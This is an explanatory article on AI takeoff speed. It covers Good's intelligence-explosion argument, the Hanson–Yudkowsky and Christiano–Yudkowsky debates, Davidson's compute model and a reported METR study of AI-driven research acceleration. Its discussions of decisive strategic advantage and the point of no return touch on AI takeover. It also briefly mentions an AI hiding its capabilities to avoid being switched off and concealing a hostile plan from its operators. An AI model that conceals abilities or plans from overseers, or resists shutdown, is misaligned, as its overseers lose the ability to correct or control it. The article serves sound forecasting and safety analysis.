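# Fast and slow AI takeoff: hardware overhang, experimental bottlenecks and decisive strategic advantage

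## What an AI takeoff is and how the dispute began

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that roughly matches people at intellectual work to AI far beyond human ability. Researchers have argued since 2008 about how long this transition would take, with estimates from hours to decades. They also disagree about whether AI's abilities would jump or increase gradually, and whether the leading country, company or machine would gain control over the rest.

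A takeoff is usually measured from human-level AI, which can do roughly the intellectual work people do, to superintelligence, which greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. Neither has a sharp boundary. A system can excel at mathematics and still fail at tasks that an office junior manages, so two people watching the same events could disagree by years about when takeoff began. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes taking off as something like going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for whether it has happened are generally ambiguous. A forecast of a "fast" or "slow" takeoff means little unless the forecaster specifies a start, an end and a measure of speed.

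### Training, running and compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer gives the network an example or a task, measures how far the output falls short, shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeats this a great many times. The developer then saves the numbers as a file. Running the system means passing new input through the trained network to get an answer.

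Training an AI system costs a great deal, and the developer pays before the system does any useful work. Running it costs little per answer, but that cost recurs with every answer and every copy. Copying the system's file costs almost nothing, so the number of copies at work depends mainly on how many chips their owner can spare. Human experts cannot be copied, so each new one takes decades to educate.

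Compute is computing power, measured in arithmetic operations. An AI company uses it to train systems, to run finished ones, and to test ideas for better ones. Research needs compute because an engineer who thinks of a new training method usually has to train a model with it to find out whether it works.

AI progress comes partly from more hardware and partly from better algorithms, meaning better methods of building and training a network. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall capability as the product of the two. Suppose a developer uses four times as much training compute as before, and has also found methods that get the same result from a third of the compute. The new system should then be about as capable as one trained by the old methods on twelve times the compute. Researchers call that combined figure effective compute. New chips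 require factories, electricity and money, whereas a better algorithm is software and runs on the chips a company already has. The fastest takeoff scenarios therefore rely on better algorithms.

### Good's argument

The case for a rapid takeoff goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wanted such a machine built soon, and held that human survival depended on it. His argument is short enough to set out whole:

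1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines even better than itself.
4. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

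The move from the third step to the fourth assumes that the process repeats. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third, each better than the one before at intellectual work, including AI research. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the design of better AI, which then contributes more.

Repeated improvement alone does not produce an intelligence explosion. If one generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, the next by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent and so on, the improvements never stop, but the total gain never gets much above 21 per cent. The hypothesis depends on intelligence being repeatedly improvable without rapidly diminishing returns. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) identifies this assumption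 in the literature that descends from Good. Good's argument also includes no timescale. If each generation took ten years to design, build and test, his conclusion could still come true, but the takeoff would not be fast. Ord calls the duration of one cycle of improvement the generation time, and the mathematics of the feedback depends heavily on whether that time can keep shrinking.

People use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses, and news reports in 2026 often mix them. Ord deliberately uses it broadly, to cover cases where humans still do nearly all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. His examples of partial automation include AI that found better optimisation algorithms for training networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*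 reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. Recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense began years ago, but in the narrow sense it had not begun at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, when outside researchers examined the company in the autumn of 2026. The broad sense is more useful for questions of speed because it leaves open how strong the feedback is.

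### From the 2008 debate to measurements inside a company

The present dispute began in late 2008 with a long exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias* between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, a central question was whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly, an event both men called "foom". Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people contributing many inventions over decades and no single moment at which the world changed. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be software copies of human brains, an assumption that has dated his version of the argument. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. In a separate 2008 text, which Luuk quotes, he wrote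 of self-improvement reaching superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less" once it had passed a critical point. According to Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two debated again in person in June 2011.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute much of its vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

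Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), then became the leading defender of gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely. He expected the second, and his proposed test for it was whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The takeoff he called "slow" is still quick by ordinary standards, and a transition of a few years would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

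Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question directly in late 2021, in blog posts and online chats, largely over whether powerful AI would be preceded by weaker but still impressive systems. In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model that derives the length of a takeoff from the growth of compute and algorithms. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, his central prediction is that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year. Progress can be continuous, with each system only somewhat better than the last, and still be very fast. The essay compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden steps.

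The discussion became more quantitative in 2025 and 2026. Several groups, among them Eth and Davidson in 2025, adapted economists' growth equations to ask when AI research done by AI would accelerate. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to figures quoted in The Indian Express, they estimated that scores on Anthropic's own composite index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and judged that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

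Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up may also hold only for well-specified tasks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The measurement still changed the dispute, from Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about a feedback loop that nobody could observe to an argument in late 2026 about how strong an apparently running loop was and whether it would compound. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote that if it does compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

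### Why the speed matters

The speed of a takeoff most directly affects how much time people have to respond. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another *Astral Codex Ten* essay, contrasts the two cases. In a slow takeoff, everyone can see that something enormous is happening before the situation becomes desperate, and there is time to test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments. In a sudden takeoff, transformative AI arrives while conventional opinion still puts it thirty years away, so safety measures have to be worked out beforehand, without trial and error. The expected speed therefore changes what is worth doing now. People who expect a takeoff to last decades have more reason to build up the capacity to steer governments and companies, while those who expect it to take weeks have more reason to get the technical details right in advance.

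Much safety work takes the same time however fast research moves. METR's review took eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed two further unreleased models between August and October. If the development cycle keeps shortening, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, there will be less time to verify that each new model is safe before it helps to build the next. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it, such as safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's efforts to understand what is happening. He may be too pessimistic about safety research, since AI can help with that too, but boards, courts and parliaments are harder to speed up.

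Anthropic has tied some of its precautions to how much AI speeds up its progress. 80,000 Hours explains that the company plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development, by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. KSL quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of that policy, as telling readers of the METR report that the rate of acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

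Speed also affects whether weaker systems give warning of what stronger ones will do. Faults in a moderately capable model can teach developers what to fix while the stakes are still modest. Ord points out that if each release is a much larger step than the last, society loses the chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability. A long takeoff does not guarantee such warnings, however. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's reply that regulation can keep useful but imperfect systems off the market, so that their effects never appear in economic statistics, and that an AI that expects people to switch it off may hide how capable it is. Underlying progress could then be smooth while people saw little sign of it until very late.

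Takeoff speed also affects how far the leader is ahead of its rivals. Suppose a competitor trails by six months. If effective compute doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen such gaps and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Whether that would be worse depends partly on who wins. A sudden takeoff could leave the outcome to one developer, careful or reckless. A slow one would leave it to ordinary political and economic competition, where there would be many chances to influence events but nobody would control them.

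### The questions in dispute

Most of what follows concerns three questions. One is whether the world already has far more chips than a new AI needs. If it does, the AI's owner could run very many copies, or very fast ones, almost at once. Researchers call this surplus a hardware overhang, and it would shorten a takeoff even if nobody built another chip.

The next question is whether experiments hold progress back. Yudkowsky once imagined minds running a million times as fast as human ones, so that they did a year of thinking in thirty-one seconds. He asked whether such minds would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computing hardware. Luuk answers that discoveries about the physical world require tests, which take time that no amount of intelligence can eliminate. Testing new AI methods raises a similar difficulty because it uses up compute.

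The last question is whether a leader could dominate. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A lead of a few months is more likely to grow into such an advantage if spare hardware is plentiful and experiments are quick.

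## Ways to define how fast a takeoff is

Bostrom, Christiano and Davidson each proposed a measure of takeoff speed, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the time between named levels of AI ability. The four measures have different start and end points, so the same events can count as fast by one measure and slow by another.

### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. He calls a point within that period the "crossover", after which most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. A takeoff is fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Taken literally, these ranges don't cover a takeoff of three weeks.

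Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes months and slow if it takes years, so they would call a two-year takeoff slow, whereas Bostrom would call it moderate. They also allow the end of a takeoff to be defined differently, as a world in which AIs do almost all economically productive work.

The start and end points are harder to define than the ranges. Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls both "very slippery". She thinks people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) within a year or two often mean a milder version than other forecasters do. Measuring takeoff from a milder version sets the starting point earlier, which makes the expected takeoff look longer.

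Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by AI's effects on the outside world, including progress in physical technology. One of her measures is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make per calendar year if AI automated all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On a typical fast view, automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, and that AI develops centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On a slow view, the feedback also needs robots and factories, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

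### Growth in world output

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. AI Impacts quotes a companion condition, that output should double over eight years before it doubles over two. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in eight requires about 9 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, close to the recent rate, output takes about 23 years to double.

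In Christiano's test, the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any sudden boom would count as slow, because output would also double over a four-year period that included the boom year. The test is also stricter than everyday use of the term "slow takeoff". A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a slow takeoff as one in which output might grow by 10 to 30 per cent a year before accelerating further. At 10 per cent a year, output grows by only 46 per cent in four years, so going straight from that rate to doubling in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

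Christiano later worked through a simple case near the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. Suppose AI workers can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, since the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 of human output, and the total was barely above one unit. AI alone therefore almost doubles output over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff is slow.

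If AI output quadruples every year instead, AI raises total output by only about half in the four years before output first doubles in a single year, so the takeoff counts as fast. A modest difference in growth rates can therefore change whether a takeoff is classed as fast or slow. Christiano gave a 30 per cent chance of a fast takeoff when he proposed the test, and later 40 to 50 per cent, but he placed nearly all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow.

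### From 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff over an earlier period, which ends about where Bostrom's begins. The period runs from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year if they made this a priority. There must also be enough compute to run AIs in place of everyone who does those tasks. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber interpreting what he sees.

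Davidson admits that 20 per cent is a fairly arbitrary starting point. At 5 per cent, a single success such as self-driving cars could mark the start, and at 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the world. He estimated that AI at the 20 per cent mark could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, if firms used it wherever it was profitable. He chose this period because he thought the larger disagreement was about the years before human-level AI.

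Davidson's calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20 per cent of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He based this on several weak clues. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. A very speculative extrapolation from human brain size and IQ gives a factor closer to 100. But that extrapolation treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI may use unusual strengths, such as memory, to automate 20 per cent of tasks long before it can do the rest.

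The speed depends on spending, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and the quality of algorithms. Effective compute is the product of the three, so their growth rates add. Davidson reached his result in stages:

- With rising human investment alone, effective compute in the largest training run grows about threefold a year, and the takeoff lasts about 8 years.
- A more careful treatment of investment, with further bottlenecks, lengthens it to about 12 years.
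- Letting AI contribute to research and to the wider economy shortens it to about 5 years.
- Running the model many times over a range of values for its uncertain inputs gives a median of about 3 years.

The third stage uses a formula from economics. If AI automates a share *x* of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). Running many more AIs on the automated tasks raises output further, until the remaining human tasks limit it. Davidson's best guess for the maximum multiplier was 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating half the tasks would then multiply output by between 2 and 8, and automating a fifth by between 1.25 and about 2. He applied the same reasoning to research, so in his model AI speeds up its own development well before it can do every task.

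Davidson then adjusted the model's results by judgement to allow for sudden jumps and for delays in using new systems. All the estimates below assume that full automation arrives by 2100.

| Probability of a shorter takeoff | Tasks across the economy | AI software and hardware research only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
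| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

A takeoff looks longer when it is measured by the automation of AI research alone, rather than of all cognitive work, because the measurement starts earlier. Davidson thought AI research might be considerably easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20 per cent of all cognitive work, it might already be doing most AI research, and progress would already be very fast, so a measurement starting then would leave out the slower early years.

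The probabilities also depend heavily on how hard AGI is to build. Davidson's median assumption was that training it with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations. If the figure were 10^31, he would raise the chance of a takeoff under one year from about 25 per cent to 40 per cent, and under three years from 50 per cent to 70 per cent. If AGI needs less compute, developers have less scaling up left to do, and they can do much of it quickly by moving a larger share of the world's existing chips onto one training run. Davidson also assumed that investors would wake up to AI around 2034, a date that Astral Codex Ten criticised as far too conservative in 2023. His three-year median dates from early 2023 and assumes that AGI is hard to build.

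### Intervals between named levels

A forecaster can also name several levels of AI ability and estimate the time between each pair, as the AI Futures Project does. One interval might run from AI that triples the output of research staff to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete, and the next from there to superintelligence. These intervals show where progress speeds up or stalls, which a single start and finish would hide, and they do not depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI. However, they give no single answer to whether a takeoff was fast. Outsiders may also be unable to tell when a company has reached a level, since the company may never release the first system to do so.

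### Duration, continuity and scope

People use "fast" to describe at least three properties of a takeoff: how long it takes, how large its steps are, and whether it happens in one project or across the world. Christiano's original contrast between a breakthrough in a small group and a continuous, widespread acceleration combined these properties, but they can vary independently.

How long a takeoff lasts is separate from whether progress is continuous. Suppose the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33 operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10^34. Developers could cross that roughly threefold gap in a year by steadily adding compute, so the takeoff would be short but continuous. Alternatively, a single discovery could produce human-level AI overnight, which might then take thirty years to reach superintelligence. That takeoff would begin with a jump but still be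 slow on Bostrom's scale. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* therefore distinguishes length from continuity, and notes that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, usually speaks only of a slow takeoff.

The measures also differ in scope. Bostrom's measure needs only one superintelligent system, so a takeoff can finish inside a single laboratory while the rest of the world carries on as before. World output doubles only if people use AI widely, or if one project becomes productive enough to match the entire existing economy. The length of a takeoff matters for whether governments will have time to react. Whether one company will pull ahead of the others is a question about scope, and length alone is little help in answering it.

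### One takeoff under four measures

In a hypothetical takeoff, AI's abilities rise smoothly for six years. At the start, AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. After two years it triples the output of research staff, after four it can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, and after five it makes the best human scientists obsolete. It reaches superintelligence at the end of year six. World output grows by about 4 per cent a year for those six years, then more than doubles in year seven.

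| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | 2 years, which is moderate |
| Christiano: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | No four-year doubling, so fast |
| Davidson: 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks | 4 years, slightly longer than his median |
| Intervals between named levels | 3 years from tripled research output to obsolete scientists, then 1 year to superintelligence |

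At 4 per cent a year, output grows only 17 per cent in four years, far short of doubling, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the same takeoff slow because it took two years from human level. Ability rose continuously but output jumped, so whether the takeoff was continuous depends on which of the two is measured.

The example depends on firms making little use of AI that could earn them trillions of dollars. Davidson therefore distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. If AI did what its developers intended, he expected its actual use to take about ten years to change, compared with three for its abilities, because firms reorganise slowly, workers resist replacement, and people hesitate to hand over decisions. Companies might also keep their best systems for AI research instead of selling access to them. He still thought extreme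 delay unlikely, giving about a 15 per cent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. He called that figure especially uncertain.

### Whether to measure output

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that economic growth is a poor guide to takeoff speed because it may speed up too late to matter. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would lead to both that point and faster growth, but through different abilities and after different delays. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be well worth the price to a political faction, even though it would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Winning a political struggle may also take less time than designing products, building factories and displacing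 established firms. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market.

Kokotajlo offered European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans, but on his reading growth in world output did not clearly accelerate until around 1850. Christiano objected that Europe's economy was already growing unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population, for example, grew about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and about 0.39 per cent a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. World totals can still hide rapid change in the leading countries, and both men preferred to look at those countries' output.

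Output statistics also measure some kinds of progress poorly. Suppose AI makes half the goods in a standard basket ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the rest unchanged. The basket then costs 55 per cent of its original price. If AI makes that half a further thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about 50 per cent of its original price.

Kokotajlo would instead define a takeoff as slower the more it meets five conditions before the point of no return:

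- smaller AI failures give people something to learn from;
- the leading AIs differ from one another;
- many more people worry about the risks;
- several projects share the leading position;
- the world has already become strange, with many important changes under way.

Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which this definition and Christiano's would give opposite answers. In the first, weaker AI is highly profitable and everyone is alarmed, but delays in adoption hold economic growth near 3 per cent until it jumps to 300 per cent. Kokotajlo calls this takeoff slow, while Christiano's test makes it fast. In the second, a government gathers a country's computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.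 Kokotajlo calls this takeoff fast, while Christiano's test makes it slow.

Christiano keeps output as the measure because he regards it as a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. AI that could give a country overwhelming power should also be able to do a great deal of ordinary work. He also told Kokotajlo that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could use a system to speed up the economy before a substantially better one replaced it. Another advantage of output is that national statistics offices publish figures for it. Kokotajlo admits that his own definition has no precise criteria, so two people could agree about every event and still disagree about whether the world had become strange enough to meet it.

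Kokotajlo argues persuasively that growth could come too late to serve as a warning. The output test is still useful for a narrower question, whether AI will visibly transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky dislikes Christiano's framing, but he said he would happily argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, provided an AI's rapid conversion of the solar system counted as the one-year doubling. Their forecasts therefore differ on this test, even though output is neither man's main concern.

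### The dispute over the word "slow"

Christiano holds that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. He and his opponents agree that superintelligence would change everything, but they disagree about the period before it, when he expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with two curves of AI progress that end at the same place. The gradual curve is higher than the sudden one at every earlier moment, so the "slow" takeoff reaches each intermediate level of progress sooner.

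Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous in 2021. It compares the curves as if both sides expected superintelligence on the same date, but he pointed out that the expected date depends on how one thinks intelligence improves. Suppose one person expects a sudden takeoff in 2030 and another expects a gradual one from 2029 to 2040. The gradual takeoff has larger effects in 2029, but the sudden one is ahead for most of the following decade. In Yudkowsky's view, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from today. Cotra likewise thinks they probably expect a longer wait for fully automated science. A slower takeoff therefore brings large effects sooner relative to the date of superintelligence, but often not relative to the present.

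*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the term "slow takeoff" because newcomers who hear it predictably conclude that powerful AI is a long way off. The essay says this mistake will probably have real consequences. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. It says "continuous" and "discontinuous" would also do, but that people probably wouldn't stick to such long words.

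Critics replied that "smooth" describes the shape of progress but not its length, since a smooth takeoff can be over within a year. "Long takeoff" and "short takeoff" would be more exact, but they sound too much like "long timelines" and "short timelines", the usual terms for how far away powerful AI is. Davidson avoids the labels and gives the number of years between two stated milestones.

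## Whether powerful AI arrives by a jump or a ramp

Christiano expects AI to become powerful by a ramp, while Yudkowsky thinks a jump is more likely. A ramp is continuous progress in usefulness as well as ability. In a jump, a system does something hugely consequential that earlier systems could hardly do. Both discuss many of the same cases, including human evolution, nuclear reactors and Go-playing programs, but draw opposite lessons from them.

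### Christiano's argument for a ramp

Christiano's argument has three premises:

1. Many people are trying to build very powerful AI, because it would be worth a great deal.
2. For most things, a slightly worse version is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone usually builds the worse version first.
3. A slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already have very large effects.

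If all three hold, slightly weaker AI will already have changed the world by the time the first extremely powerful AI appears. The weaker AI might be slower, more expensive, less reliable or less general, and its developers can choose which of these drawbacks to accept.

Much of the argument for a ramp is economic. Christiano reasons that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth someone's while to spend half as much on an AI that could only transform the world, and to collect six months of huge profits. He applies this only to the best system anyone has. A single laboratory's system may suddenly start working after one mistake is fixed, but the leaders have already made the easy fixes.

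The first premise therefore depends on how much people already spend. Christiano expects larger jumps in neglected areas, where a serious effort can find large gains that nobody has looked for. He told Yudkowsky in 2021 that he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. A system that is mediocre at this work should come before one that is excellent at it. An early system might double the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months, and the one after that might take three months. If some AI could take off in a day, a system from years earlier could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first.

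### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson also expects a ramp, but he bases his argument on what intelligence consists of rather than on competition between developers, as Christiano does. In Hanson's view, "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which a mind manages by combining many specialised tools. A system that performs well across the whole economy would need thousands of good components, so no single discovery could improve all of them at once. He compares expecting one project to invent superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging it in his workshop.

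Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few large advances account for most of it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argues that innovation usually isn't very lumpy. The most-cited academic papers receive only a small share of all citations, and the pattern is about the same in every field. The best available locomotive has also improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest improvements making up a small part of the total. He adds that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works, which spreads out its effects.

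The locomotives are better evidence than the citations. A citation shows that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning, which is a poor measure of how much the paper improved anything. If citations follow the same pattern in every field, that pattern may reflect academic habits more than how technology advances.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson nevertheless puts the chance that one AI suddenly and secretly outgrows its owners' control at much less than one per cent. He argues that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three properties should be rarer still. This argument is weaker if the properties tend to occur together. They might in AI, because a large and general advance would give its owner a strong reason to keep it secret.

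AI development since 2008 has gone partly against Hanson. He took Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, seriously. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of their debate, counts this clearly in Yudkowsky's favour, because modern language models learn from text by a general method and don't need Cyc's hand-written facts. But Hanson's picture fits the engineering better. Altman has described GPT-4 as an improvement on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, although much of the difference also came from using far more compute.

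Even if AI needs many small innovations, its progress need not be a ramp. A clock's parts can be made one at a time over several years, but the clock won't run until the last gear is in place. Hanson's conclusion holds only if each innovation makes the system a little better as it arrives.

### Yudkowsky's reply: thresholds

Yudkowsky objects to each of Christiano's premises. Many people may be working on AI but few on the approach that matters. Even in an industry that attracts trillions of dollars, one company could invest a billion in an obscure method before anyone else had invested a hundred million. He cites AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. It shocked specialists in 2020, and Yudkowsky thinks only DeepMind knew how to combine the ideas behind it.

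He accepts that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI will usually exist first, but it may come only an hour earlier or do nothing useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these were not working aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. Likewise, an AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the final system's ability.

He also thinks the worse version may not have large effects. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. A small gain in ability can also change what it makes sense for an AI to do. An AI that could conceal only 95 per cent of a hostile plan would have reason to wait, because its operators would probably notice the rest, but it might act at once if it could conceal the whole plan.

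These examples show that the second and third premises have exceptions, which Christiano's word "most" already allows, but they do not show how common the exceptions are. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky prefers comparisons with Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers, while Christiano prefers comparisons with chess programs, ships, computers and the Industrial Revolution.

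### Nuclear chain reactions

A nuclear chain reaction is the most exact example of a small change with an abrupt result. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one.

Suppose a million nuclei split in the first generation of a chain reaction, and each split causes an average of *k* more. After 10,000 more generations, about 45 nuclei split per generation if *k* is 0.999, and about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001. Yudkowsky uses this threshold to answer Christiano's point that mediocre self-improvement must come before excellent self-improvement. He says the mediocre system may come first, but if each improvement leads to slightly less than one more of the same size, people can learn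 little from that system about what happens when the figure passes one.

Christiano could use the same arithmetic to give a partial answer. If an outside source keeps supplying neutrons to a reactor below the threshold, the reactor multiplies them by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 tracked this rise to predict when the reactor would become self-sustaining. Human researchers similarly keep supplying AI development with new ideas, so AI should multiply their output more and more before AI development could continue without them, which would give people a warning if they measured the right quantity.

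Passing the threshold does not guarantee speed either. With a multiplication factor of 1.001, a reaction needs about 700 generations to double. In a bomb, where a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, that is almost instantaneous. If each generation of AI took four months, doubling would take more than two centuries. A fast takeoff needs a factor well above one, very short generations, or both.

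Christiano thinks nuclear weapons are probably the best historical case against his view, but he thinks physics explains why they were exceptional. Nuclear reactions release far more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and explosive power matters a great deal in war. He did not find an equally strong reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

### Human evolution

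Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, and only humans developed science and took over the planet. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase had such consequences. Yudkowsky concludes that minds can cross a threshold of generality. Evolution selected human ancestors for skills such as chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power stations.

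If animal intelligence began 500 million years ago and AI began in 1955, scaling the two histories to the same length makes seven million years of the first correspond to about one year of the second. The essay itself calls this comparison forced. Taken at face value, it would leave about a year between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI, too little time for the weaker system to transform the economy first.

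Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up a culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but a chimpanzee would have gained little from them. Once these skills became useful, evolution improved them quickly. The essay compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees its sales leap from almost nothing to millions. AI companies look for useful abilities all the time, so Christiano does not expect them to leave such a large gain unexploited.

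The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He asked why other animals lack advanced culture, and gave three possible explanations:

- Culture is not very useful to animals without strong general and social abilities (40 per cent likely to be the main reason).
- Culture would be useful, but evolution did not select for it directly (45 per cent).
- Culture is too complex for such animals to acquire (15 per cent).

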